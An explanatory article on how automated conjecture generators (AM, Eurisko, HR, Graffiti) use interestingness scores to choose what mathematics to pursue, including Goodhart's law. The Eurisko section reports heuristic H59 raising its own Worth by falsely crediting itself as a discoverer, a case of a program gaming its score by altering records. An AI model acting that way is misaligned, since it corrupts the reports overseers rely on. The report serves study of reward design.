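# Steering automated conjecture-making with measures of mathematical interestingness

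## Why machines that propose mathematics need a way to choose

Automated conjecture-making is the part of artificial intelligence research that builds conjecture generators, programs that propose mathematical statements not yet known to be true, rather than only proving or checking statements a person supplies. Researchers have built them since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's program AM started with sets and arrived at prime numbers, and many of the newest run on large language models. Conjecture generators can produce far more than anyone can read, so each needs an interestingness measure, a computable score meant to estimate how much a concept, conjecture or theorem deserves attention. This score is nearly always a proxy, an easily computed quantity that stands in for the judgement its designer cares about.

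### Truth is not enough

A computer can list true statements forever. It starts from the axioms of a formal system, applies every rule of deduction in every possible way, writes down the results and repeats. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called this the British Museum algorithm. They used it as the baseline for their Logic Theory Machine, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic, which they described in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). Given unlimited time, the algorithm reaches every theorem, but Gangloff observes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

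In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) show how quickly useless truths can multiply, using what they call the silliest example. Joining every pair of *k* true propositions with "and" produces new true statements, which can be joined in pairs again. Ignoring small factors, *j* rounds of this produce *k* to the power 2^*j* statements. By this estimate, ten starting facts give about 10³² truths after five rounds, but a reader who knew the original ten learns nothing from the rest.

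Other dull truths look a little more like mathematics. One is that an object has a property exactly when it does not fail to have it. Another comes from graph theory, which studies networks of points joined by lines, and says that any numerical quantity of a graph is at most itself plus one. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, use both as examples of what a discovery program should avoid. By contrast, Colton's own program, HR, produced the theorem that if the divisors of a whole number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, 16 has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. All three statements pass a truth test, which checks them against stored examples or numerical values.

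A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Lean is one that has become popular among mathematicians. The user states a theorem in Lean's language and enters proof steps, each of which turns the current goal into simpler goals, until none remain. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, illustrate this with the statement that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. If the definition of addition says only that *m* + 0 = *m* and *m* + (*n* + 1) = (*m* + *n*) + 1, the statement needs a proof by induction. Lean accepts the proof only if it shows both that the statement holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for *n*, it holds for *n* + 1.

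Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* have recorded 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions from 588 contributors, over a third more theorems than Yang and colleagues reported in 2024. Someone had to judge each theorem worth adding, since Lean would also have accepted the 10³² conjunctions.

In 2026, proofs became cheap enough that choosing which mathematics to pursue began to matter in practice. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that AI systems found acceptable solutions to seven of ten unpublished research problems in the second round of an independent test called First Proof, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, describes journals that have stopped evaluating new manuscripts because of the volume of automated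 submissions. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which covers AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, telling significant discoveries from correct but uninteresting statements may become a defining research skill. Gangloff makes the same point about machines, arguing that selection becomes the bottleneck once generation is easy.

### The loop

Conjecture generators differ greatly in their machinery, but they share a loop in which the program generates candidates, tests or proves them, selects some, and builds on those. Barkeshli and colleagues trace this loop in systems as different as Graffiti, a graph-theory program from the 1980s, and Minimo, a recent program that trains itself to prove its own conjectures.

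Programs that propose mathematics often use production rules, which are fixed operations that make a new concept or conjecture from existing ones. For example, one rule turns "*d* divides *n*" into "the number of divisors of *n*". Another sets that number equal to two, which defines the prime numbers. The program may then conjecture that every prime is odd.

Testing refutes that conjecture, since 2 is prime. Some systems stop at a truth test. Others pass the surviving conjectures to a prover, and many recent ones also use the successful and failed proofs to improve the prover or the generator. In the selection stage, the program then assigns scores and decides what to keep. The order varies, since a program can save time by discarding unpromising conjectures before testing them. The program adds what it keeps to its stock of material and applies the production rules to the larger stock.

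The selection step is necessary because the number of candidates grows exponentially. Suppose every item yields a hundred new ones. A program that starts from one item and builds on everything faces ten billion candidates in the fifth round. If it keeps only the best ten each time, it never has to examine more than a thousand candidates per round, but it misses anything the discarded items might have led to. For Barkeshli and colleagues, the decisive test of the whole loop is whether it keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As of April 2026, they knew of no system that had passed.

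### Filter, ranking, reward

Colton and colleagues describe three ways to use an interestingness measure in this loop. It can filter the results a person sees, or rank concepts and conjectures to determine which one the program works on next. A stricter alternative to ranking is for the designer to build the measure into the search space, so that the program cannot construct certain things at all. HR, for instance, could not apply two negations in a row.

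The third use, found mostly in recent systems, is as a training reward, a number that a learning algorithm is designed to maximize. The generator is a model with adjustable numerical weights. Over many repetitions, it produces a statement, the measure assigns a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring statements more likely.

The score may come from a formula, such as the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, or from a language-model judge, a language model instructed to rate how interesting or significant a statement is. With a judge, the designer doesn't have to define interest. But Gangloff questions whether the rating reflects the result itself or the model's memory of famous results.

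The damage a bad measure does depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose a measure favours long statements, on the theory that they contain more. In a filter, it puts conjunctions (statements joined by "and") at the top of the output. The reader can change the formula and rescore the same output, so nothing is lost if the program has stored everything. In a ranking, it leads the program to join those conjunctions to one another in the next round. The results are longer and score higher still, and after a few rounds there is little else in the stock. Changing the formula at that point does not bring back the concepts the program never built. In a reward, it causes training to shift the generator towards conjunctions until it produces hardly anything else, and the generator then has to be retrained from an earlier state.

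Tao explains the general mechanism through Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He applies it to the goals of the mathematical profession. Solving problems, building theories and training students used to advance together, so any one of them could serve as a rough proxy for the others, but heavy optimization of one can weaken that link. The argument seems to apply to scores inside a program too. Among statements that people wrote without trying to make them long, longer ones probably do contain more on average, but length becomes a very poor guide to content once a generator is searching for long statements.

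### Interest and its neighbours

Nobody has a formula for mathematical interest, so designers compute a proxy, usually difficulty, novelty, usefulness or surprise. A conjecture can score high on any one of these without being interesting, and without scoring high on the others.

Difficulty is the amount of work a proof takes, and it doesn't by itself make a statement interesting. The statement that gives the millionth decimal digit of π is short and takes a long computation to prove, but hardly anyone wants it as a theorem. An interesting theorem can also be easy to prove, as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Difficulty depends on the prover as well as the statement. Still, it almost certainly matters. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's last theorem, which says that two *n*th powers of positive whole numbers can't add up to a third when *n*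 is greater than 2, might have ended up in the appendix of a textbook had it been easy to prove.

Novelty is the distance between a statement and what the system or the literature already has. "The square root of 1,000,003 is irrational" may be new in the sense that nobody has written it down. It is a new theorem for a program whose library contains only the case of √2, but a corollary that adds nothing if the library contains the general result for square roots of primes. In either case, the proof is the old one with a different number in it.

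A result or definition is useful if it helps mathematicians prove, shorten or state other things. Gauss's notation *a* ≡ *b* (mod *n*) means only that *n* divides *a* − *b*. It contains no new fact, so a program that chose by novelty would discard it, but it shortened much of number theory by letting people calculate with remainders almost as they do with ordinary numbers.

Surprise is the gap between a statement and what an observer would have expected. When asked what makes a good conjecture, the mathematician John Conway replied that "it should be outrageous". HR's theorem about divisors is somewhat surprising in this way, because a prime sum of divisors has no visible connection to a prime number of divisors. The surprise fades with knowledge, though, and a reader who sees the proof at once would feel none. If two numbers have no common factor, the sum of the divisors of their product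 is the product of their divisor sums, so a number whose divisor sum is prime must be a power of a single prime, *p*^*a*. It has *a* + 1 divisors, with sum 1 + *p* + … + *p*^*a*, and that sum factors whenever *a* + 1 does, so *a* + 1 must be prime.

These quantities are meant to approximate an overall judgment of interestingness. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes is easy to prove and more than two thousand years old, yet mathematicians still teach it. Gangloff offers one explanation, that a result is interesting if it deserves a place in the compact framework from which mathematicians can rebuild the rest. He notes that this is the view from pure mathematics, and a physicist may care more about what a theorem allows one to calculate. Colton and colleagues point out that a program also usually has to score a concept as soon as it creates it, while mathematicians may take decades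 to find out how valuable a concept is.

### How to tell whether a measure works

A measure of interestingness has to be checked against something other than itself, so researchers have looked for external tests. The oldest is rediscovery, which gives a program elementary material and checks whether it arrives at concepts people already value. This test is easy to run and has clear answers. FERMAT, a training environment for theory-forming programs that George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), builds rediscovery into the reward, which depends on reproducing a given set of goals. Success shows that the measure can lead to worthwhile concepts, but not that it would identify valuable ones in unfamiliar mathematics. The designer, who knows the target concepts, may also have unintentionally chosen starting concepts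 or rules that favor them, and a language model may have seen them in its training data.

Papers by mathematicians are harder to dismiss as evidence that a program's conjectures are interesting. Graffiti's conjectures led to many publications in graph theory, so specialists thought at least some of them worth their time. But Siemion Fajtlowicz, who wrote the program, supplied many of its concepts and removed conjectures that were trivial to prove, so the publications don't show how much of this success was due to his taste and how much to the program. They also don't show what fraction of the conjectures interested anyone, because the journals don't record the ones that everyone ignored.

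Experts can instead rate how interesting statements are. This is the only measure that comes from asking people that question directly, and it allows controlled comparisons, for example between two theorems that differ in a single respect. Experts have little time, so the samples tend to be small, and a rating given in a minute may not match what the same person would choose to work on for a year.

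Gangloff turns to choices that mathematicians have already made in their work: which theorems are listed as main results in a Mathlib file, which have names, which appear on lists such as Freek Wiedijk's 100 theorems, and which are stated in the introduction to a paper. There are thousands of these choices, and nobody made them with a study in mind. However, they don't come with reasons. A theorem may be on a list because it is good for teaching, and each list has its own conventions.

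Finally, later use shows whether other people needed the result. Barkeshli and colleagues propose tracking citations to measure how widely mathematicians adopt concepts that machines discover. For a new definition, this may be the strongest evidence available, but it comes years too late to guide the program that proposed it. Raw counts also favour basic facts that are used everywhere, even if they aren't especially interesting. A huge number of proofs rely on the fact that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, but few mathematicians would call it the most interesting theorem they know.

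## AM, Eurisko and HR: interest scores written by hand, 1976–2002

Lenat built AM for his doctorate at Stanford. It started with 115 elementary concepts, such as set, list, equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to do in a given situation. It had no concept of number and could not prove anything. Lenat (1976) reports that the program defined the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Lenat wrote every formula that steered the program and chose its starting values.

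### Tasks, reasons and worth

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalizations and conjectures. Most of the slots were empty at first. One slot, called Worth, held a number between 0 and 1000. Each task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept, for example "find examples of primes". AM kept its tasks on a list called the agenda. It always carried out the task with the highest priority, then added any new tasks that resulted. The agenda could hold thousands of tasks, but AM had time for only about two hundred in a typical run.

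Each AM heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason and a numerical rating for it. One heuristic proposed generalizing conditions that very rarely held, because a slightly looser condition might be more interesting. Its reason's rating was three times the ratio of failures to successes. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, only two pairs were equal, so the reason for the task "generalize list equality" was rated 3 × 242/2 = 363.

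A single formula turned the reasons into a priority:

priority = min(1, √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Here the *R*s are the ratings of the reasons, *A* is a fixed value for the type of action, *F* is a fixed value for the slot, and *C* is the concept's current Worth. Lenat gives the example of the task "check the examples of primes", with four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root is about 648, which gives a factor of 0.648. With *A* = 100, *F* = 700 and *C* = 800, the bracket is 630, so the priority is 408. AM also used the priority to limit the time and memory spent on a task before moving on. It allowed roughly a tenth of the priority in seconds and half of it in memory cells, which here is about 41 seconds and 204 cells.

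A concept's worth fell slowly over time and rose when something interesting happened to the concept. In Colton and colleagues' paraphrase of several of the heuristics, a concept gained worth if there were interesting conjectures about it, if AM had derived it in more than one way, or if all its examples satisfied some rarely satisfied condition. It lost worth if repeated searches found few examples. Of the 43 heuristics that scored concepts, 33 transferred interest from something else, such as a closely related concept, so a high score in one place could pull a large part of the search towards it.

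### From sets to primes

AM arrived at numbers by generalizing equality. It loosened the test for equal lists until the test accepted any two lists of the same length. One standard list for each length could then serve as a natural number. In the session Lenat prints, AM defined numbers during task 44 and multiplication during task 57. It eventually reached multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and the pairing of every element of one set with every element of another. Because the four routes agreed, AM gave multiplication a high Worth. Another heuristic, to look at the inverse of any interesting function, led AM to factorizations and divisors.

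In task 65, AM computed the divisors of 26 numbers. A heuristic that favoured extreme cases then led it to look at numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 with exactly two and made them a new concept. It also found 11 with exactly three, such as 49, all perfect squares. In task 67 it took their square roots and found that every root had exactly two divisors. AM estimated the odds of a coincidence at under one in a thousand and raised three scores: divisors went from 300 to 400, numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700. The user then named the numbers with two divisors "Primes", which at that point had a lower score than their squares.

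AM next looked for patterns in factorizations. The number 12, for instance, can be written as 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3. From this one example AM formed 13 conjectures, of which two held for all 26 stored cases. One of these was that every number has a factorization consisting entirely of primes. In task 80, AM conjectured that each number has only one such factorization, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

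The same procedure applied to sums gave Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM printed a prediction that this would be "cute but useless", and Lenat agreed. The prediction came from a rule attached to the primes when AM created them, which favoured conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division. It is defensible as an estimate of usefulness, but it was a poor estimate of interest, because number theorists have worked on the conjecture since 1742.

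In another case, AM's scores were a better guide than Lenat's own taste. AM kept returning to numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, though Lenat thought these numbers far less valuable than primes. After AM found a regularity in their prime factors, Lenat worked on them by hand, and he later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

### How much the scores mattered

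Lenat tested the scores by altering them. He first set the Worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200 and let the program adjust them as usual. AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long, with long stretches of aimless work. When he held every Worth at 200 for the whole run, including those of new concepts, the slowdown grew to about a factor of five. Choosing at random among the top twenty tasks slowed AM by about a factor of three.

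Two other changes did far more damage. In one, Lenat made the starting scores equal, let AM keep every proposed task, however weak, and had it choose among them at random. Progress slowed at least a hundredfold. In the other, he left the scores alone but deleted the concept of equality. AM never found numbers, and instead produced dull facts about different kinds of list.

These were single runs that Lenat judged himself, and he warned against reading much into the exact figures. They suggest that the fine detail of the scores mattered less than the stock of concepts and the heuristics that decided which tasks reached the agenda, before the program calculated any priorities.

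The scores also sometimes misdirected AM's search. AM defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. It gave high priority to combining the empty set with one concept after another because the result kept being the empty set, and it repeatedly composed the operation "compose" with itself. Lenat added a rule that treated such regular behaviour as a warning sign, which stopped most of it. By his count, AM defined about two hundred new concepts, of which some 130 were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. The other sixty or seventy were failures, including the set of even primes, which has only one member.

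AM performed worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this to heuristics being "compiled hindsight". His heuristics captured what people had learned from working with sets and simple operations, and AM could not produce equally good ones for divisibility or primes. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, so its number theory went no further.

### What AM had really done

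In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM. According to Colton and colleagues, they particularly criticized AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's description. Lenat's thesis gives some grounds for the complaint. He writes that he touched up the wording of the printed session, and that many of the heuristics were combined in larger pieces of code, so he could not easily trace what each one contributed.

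The amount of human help is hard to determine too. Lenat states that all the discoveries he reports came from totally unguided runs. But according to the task list for one good run, the user gave AM its algorithms for square roots, factorization and divisors, and the last two lead directly to primes. "Unguided" seems to mean only that nobody chose the tasks. Even naming a concept may have guided AM, since Colton and colleagues describe it as the way a user expressed interest, after which many heuristics concentrated on that concept. They conclude that AM relied heavily on its user. A run had room for only about 170 new concepts, so steering AM towards division would have made it much more likely to find the primes.

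Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown answered in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed AM's limits to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and its early success to the fit between elementary mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its definitions. AM made new concepts by changing short Lisp programs, and in Lisp a small change to a mathematical definition often gives another sensible definition.

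For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then applying the same test to the rest, until both lists run out. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves only a check that the lists run out together. The program then tests whether they have the same length, which is the basis of counting.

This account helps explain AM's success and attributes less of it to the interest scores. If a large share of random edits produce worthwhile mathematics, a rough score is enough to find some of it. That would also explain why flattening the Worth numbers slowed AM without stopping it. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its definitions and their meaning. He also noted that AM's apparent promise had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

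### Eurisko: heuristics that rate heuristics

Eurisko, which Lenat conceived in 1976, was meant to remove AM's limit by discovering heuristics as well. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that applying AM's methods directly to the heuristics failed because each one was a large block of Lisp code, and small changes to it almost always produced a useless rule. He therefore split heuristics into many short slots, including separate ones for conditions, actions and records of past performance. Each heuristic became a concept with its own Worth, so one heuristic could rate, copy or modify another.

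One of the modifications was to a heuristic called H12. H12 had often succeeded, so another rule led Eurisko to generalize it by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the quick test of whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule a limited chance of being followed, recorded the results, and eventually kept that ban and a variant of one other rule.

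Eurisko's own creations could now affect Worth scores. H59, one of the first heuristics it created, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see what was so good about it. When he monitored it closely, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth.

This is an early case of a program gaming its own score. H59 changed the record from which Eurisko calculated the score, unlike a generator that scores well by making its statements longer. Crediting a heuristic for its discoveries is sensible as long as the list of discoverers is accurate. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that this was planned. Eurisko produced many variants and favoured those with high Worth, so a variant that raised its own Worth was bound to do well, whatever else it did.

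Lenat found the problem difficult to fix because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small part of the program into code that the rest could not modify. This kept the records accurate but did not make Worth a better guide to mathematics. His account is only one paragraph long, so it is good evidence that the failure can happen but little evidence of how often it did. On the same page he describes a heuristic that recommended eliminating all machine-made heuristics, which was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

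Eurisko's most famous success also came from loopholes. It designed the fleets that won the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of the naval wargame Traveller. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. This exploit served the actual goal of winning the game. Lenat had reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, discarding some heuristics and rewarding others. He put his own share of the credit at 60 percent.

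Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. Over about 500 hours, it considered a thousand further concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed with that judgement. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, such as looking for a fast algorithm before using an inverse function even once. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that elementary mathematics might be too well explored, or that his representation of it might be too rigid.

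### HR: concepts as tables

HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, took a simpler approach. Colton developed it with Bundy and Walsh from 1997, at first for group theory, the study of sets with a well-behaved operation such as addition or the composition of symmetries. HR represents a concept by a table of its examples. It makes new tables from old ones using ten production rules, such as counting rows, combining two tables, or listing whatever a table leaves out. HR records how it builds each table, so it can also write out a definition for it.

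For the integers from 1 to 20, a table of all pairs in which *d* divides *n* has 66 rows. Counting the rows for each *n* gives its number of divisors. Keeping the numbers for which this count is 2 gives the primes. Keeping the numbers divisible by their own count gives 1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and 18. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. Colton called these refactorable numbers.

This representation lets HR make conjectures with little extra work. When a new table is identical to an old one, HR conjectures that the two definitions are equivalent. In group theory, for example, the table of elements that satisfy *a* ∗ *a* = *a* matches the table of identity elements, which leave every element unchanged. HR split this conjecture into two implications and passed them to Otter, an automated theorem prover, which easily proved both. If Otter fails, a program called MACE searches for a counterexample.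 HR adds any counterexample to its stored examples and recalculates all its tables and scores.

The integers up to 20 show why that last step is needed. In this range, the odd refactorable numbers are 1 and 9, and so are the odd squares, so a program that compares tables would conjecture that the two concepts are the same. Every odd refactorable number is in fact a square, because it is divisible by its number of divisors, which must therefore be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. But 25 is an odd square that isn't refactorable, since it has three divisors and isn't divisible by 3. Adding 25 to the stored examples makes the two tables differ.

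HR is also designed to avoid stating a weak result when a stronger one is available. Before accepting that *P* and *R* together imply *Q*, it checks whether the statement follows from results it has already proved, and then whether *P* or *R* alone implies *Q*.

### HR's measures on the integers 1 to 20

A single concept can produce about twenty others, and any two can combine into a third, so HR needs a score to choose which concepts to build on next. Colton and colleagues describe parsimony, novelty and simplicity of construction as inversely proportional to certain counts. Later versions of HR, which Colton described in a 2002 book, also measured productivity. The measures in their simplest form, and their values for two concepts, are as follows.

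| Measure | Formula | Primes up to 20 | Refactorable numbers up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | stored examples the concept covers ÷ all stored examples | 8/20 = 0.4 | 6/20 = 0.3 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of entries in the concept's table | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of earlier concepts used to construct it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Novelty | 1 ÷ number of times HR has seen the same categorization | 1 at first | 1 at first |
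| Productivity | construction steps with the concept that gave a new concept ÷ all steps with it | depends on the run | depends on the run |
| Surprisingness | concepts used in only one of two constructions ÷ concepts used in either | for conjectures | for conjectures |

A concept's categorization is the way it sorts the stored examples into groups. Primality sorts the twenty integers into groups of eight and twelve. If HR later reaches the same grouping through another concept, novelty drops to 1/2. Both concepts have the same comprehensibility because the construction of each uses divisibility and the number of divisors.

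The surprisingness of a conjecture that two concepts are equivalent is the proportion of the concepts used to build them that appear in only one of the two constructions. Suppose HR builds the odd refactorable numbers from divisibility, the number of divisors, refactorable numbers and oddness, and builds the odd squares from multiplication, squares and oddness. Only oddness, one of the six concepts used, appears in both constructions, so the surprisingness is 5/6. A conjecture relating two concepts built in nearly the same way would score close to zero.

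The user chooses a weight for each measure, and HR adds up the weighted values:

score = *w*₁ × applicability + *w*₂ × parsimony + *w*₃ × comprehensibility + *w*₄ × novelty + …

With a weight of 1/4 on each of the first four measures, the primes score 0.506 and the refactorable numbers 0.492. The order reverses if parsimony gets more than 2.4 times the weight of applicability. The calculation leaves out the main reason mathematicians care about primes, which is that every whole number is a product of them.

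Applicability and parsimony also work against each other. For any property of the integers up to 20, parsimony is 1/(20 × applicability), so raising one lowers the other. The even primes, one of AM's embarrassing concepts, get the highest possible parsimony because their table has a single entry. Colton and colleagues say they prefer small tables because these give shorter descriptions, and add that this preference can help control the search. The user decides how to balance the two measures, and has to know in advance what sort of concept to look for.

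HR can partly correct its initial score for a concept by assessing the conjectures that involve it. A concept scores higher if it appears in a surprising conjecture. The length of Otter's proof, a rough sign of difficulty, also counts. The score for primes could therefore rise as HR finds more theorems about them, provided that it builds on primes enough to find those theorems.

The measures are easier to justify when the user can specify a task. Colton and colleagues gave HR the eight groups with at most six elements and asked for a function that gives a different value for each. HR found one that counts the triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) with *a* ∗ *b* = *c* and *b* ∗ *c* = *a*. Its values are 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18. Here, interest means closeness to a known target, and anyone can check whether HR has reached it.

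### The case of the refactorable numbers

By 2000, HR had found 14 sequences in number theory that Colton and colleagues considered interesting and that were missing from the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard catalogue. Its best-known find was the refactorable numbers, but Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already published them in 1990 as "tau numbers", after the usual symbol for the number of divisors. The catalogue was an imperfect test of novelty, since a sequence could be missing from it and still be in the literature.

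Their value is also in doubt. A mathematician who had written a paper on them later called the concept not very interesting, saying it was enjoyable recreational mathematics but unlikely to lead to deep insights. This is one person's opinion, but that person had cared enough to work on them. It also shows that a concept can be published without being very interesting.

A simpler program might have done as well as HR. It could start with ten basic properties of a whole number, including the number itself, its number of divisors and the sum of its divisors, and join them in pairs by "equals", "divides" or "is the square of". This gives 225 definitions, counting both orders where the order matters, and one of them is the definition of refactorable numbers. If a fair share of the others are about as good, HR's measures added little beyond the choice of properties and relations. The discovery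 of one pleasant sequence can't settle this without a comparison, and Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the first direct test of HR's measures in 2025.

There is a reasonable case on Colton's side. Mathematicians had independently thought the same concept worth publishing, which is the kind of agreement rediscovery tests are meant to detect. Colton and colleagues believed that the other 13 sequences were new to mathematics, and HR had found theorems about its sequences as well as definitions. HR also worked with less help than AM, since the user set the parameters beforehand and did not interrupt or redirect the search. Colton and colleagues were also careful not to present the measures as a psychological account of what mathematicians find interesting.

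### Five programs side by side

Colton and colleagues set out these ideas in a survey that compared HR and AM with three other programs. GT, which Susan Epstein wrote in the 1980s, formed concepts and proved theorems in graph theory. A program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues looked for geometric diagrams that are impossible to draw, such as a parallelogram with parallel diagonals. The third, Graffiti, tests inequalities between numerical properties of graphs and keeps those that add information.

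| Program | How it stored concepts | How it chose | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (1976) | records with slots | priorities from reasons and Worth | could name concepts and redirect the search |
| GT (1987) | rules for building graphs | enough examples, similar starting cases | could name a concept to focus on |
| Graffiti (1988) | pieces of program code | filters for trivial or uninformative conjectures | supplied concepts and removed weak conjectures |
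| Bagai and colleagues (1993) | logical descriptions of diagrams | simplest diagrams first | almost none |
| HR (1997) | tables of examples | weighted sum of measures | set weights beforehand |

A designer can do much to steer a program before any scoring begins, by choosing how it represents concepts and the order in which it searches. In GT, Epstein described each type of graph by a few starting graphs, an operation that extends them, and restrictions on its use. A star, for example, starts as a single point and grows by attaching new points to its centre. Epstein proved that 42 classical concepts of graph theory fit this format, so GT searched a space where such concepts are common. The geometry program benefited similarly from its search order. It added one point or relation at a time and never built on a diagram it had proved impossible, so it usually reached the most general version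 of a theorem first.

The survey groups the programs' reasons for interest under six headings: plausibility, novelty, surprise, applicability, comprehensibility and usefulness for a task. But the same measurement can lead to opposite judgments. The set of even primes has only one member, so one program might discard it for having too few examples, while another might rate it highly because it suggests the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime. AM and GT combined these approaches by treating a concept without examples as uninteresting but recording the conjecture that it had none.

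Colton and colleagues also separate scores that stay fixed from those that change as the theory grows. HR doesn't change a conjecture's surprisingness after calculating it. A concept's novelty falls when other concepts produce the same categorization, and AM raised a concept's Worth when it found new conjectures about it. A changing score can make up for a poor first guess, but only if the program returns to the concept often enough to collect the evidence, and AM dropped exponentiation before it had done so.

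According to the survey, only Graffiti and HR had added to mathematics by 2000. Graffiti had a far longer record, with more than sixty papers by graph theorists investigating its conjectures. It was also the only one of the five programs that mathematicians had developed and used themselves.

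## Graffiti and its successors: keeping only conjectures that add information, 1985–2025

Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. DeLaVina, who was his student in the early 1990s and helped him rewrite the program, says in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that Fajtlowicz's main interest was understanding what makes a good conjecture. He supplied Graffiti's concepts himself, whereas AM and HR built their own. These concepts were invariants, numbers that depend only on a graph's structure, such as its number of vertices (points) or edges (lines). Graffiti then looked for inequalities between them.

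### A table of graphs and numbers

Graffiti worked from a table with a row for each stored graph and a column for each invariant. In the 1980s the table could hold about 200 of each, but Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs at a time. The program generated inequalities of the forms *I* ≤ *J*, *I* ≤ *J* + *K* and *I* + *J* ≤ *K* + *L*, and discarded any that failed for a stored graph. When someone found a counterexample to a remaining inequality, Fajtlowicz added it to the table and ran the program again.

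Many inequalities that pass this test are worthless. Fajtlowicz wrote that more than half of the program consisted of heuristics for deleting true but uninteresting conjectures. One of them, irin, removed any inequality that followed from two others. For example, the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. A graph's minimum degree is at most its average degree, which is at most its maximum degree, so "minimum ≤ maximum" doesn't need to be listed separately. Another heuristic, cncl, removed inequalities with an unnecessary term. If *I* is always at most *J*, then *I* ≤ *J* + *K* adds nothing as long as *K* isn't negative.

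The echo filter dropped a conjecture about a special class, such as graphs without triangles, if it also held for a wider class. Beagle favoured inequalities between unlike concepts by arranging the invariants in family trees according to their definitions and keeping only pairs that were far enough apart.

DeLaVina later reran the old version of Graffiti to demonstrate these filters. With 19 invariants and 164 graphs, 52 inequalities fitted the table. The irin filter kept 23, six of which she thought were interesting. A strict setting of the beagle filter cut the 23 to ten, including four of those six. The share of interesting conjectures therefore rose from about a quarter to two-fifths, though this was one run and one person's judgement.

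The filters worked less well on longer lists. When DeLaVina added sums of invariants, 4,214 inequalities fitted the table. Cncl cut these to 152 and irin to 115. She removed the known and trivial ones by hand and sent the remaining 92 to Fajtlowicz, who marked five. In another run, on triangle-free graphs, 61 conjectures remained after several filters. A check against some 22,500 small graphs refuted 42 of them, and ten of the other 19 were trivial or easy to prove.

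In 1990 Fajtlowicz allowed more complicated algebraic expressions, which made things worse. The new version, Forever, had no stopping rule and produced 374 conjectures in about an hour when DeLaVina reran it. Its successor, Whatever, also invented classes of graphs to make conjectures about, and produced even more. Fajtlowicz soon abandoned both.

### The Dalmatian heuristic

Around 1991 Fajtlowicz introduced the Dalmatian heuristic, which judges a conjecture by what it adds to those already on the list. The user picks one invariant to bound. A common choice is the independence number α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. It is very hard to compute for large graphs, so mathematicians want good bounds on it. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, set out the procedure for upper bounds. The program forms an expression *u* from the other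 invariants, then does the following:

1. It rejects *u* if α is greater than *u* for any stored graph. This is the truth test.
2. It rejects *u* unless, for at least one stored graph, *u* is strictly smaller than every bound already on the list. This is the significance test.
3. It adds *u* to the list and removes any older bound that is no longer strictly the best for some stored graph.

Graffiti applied the significance test first, so it checked truth only for bounds that would add information. The third step keeps a bound only if it is strictly the best for at least one stored graph, so the list can never have more bounds than stored graphs.

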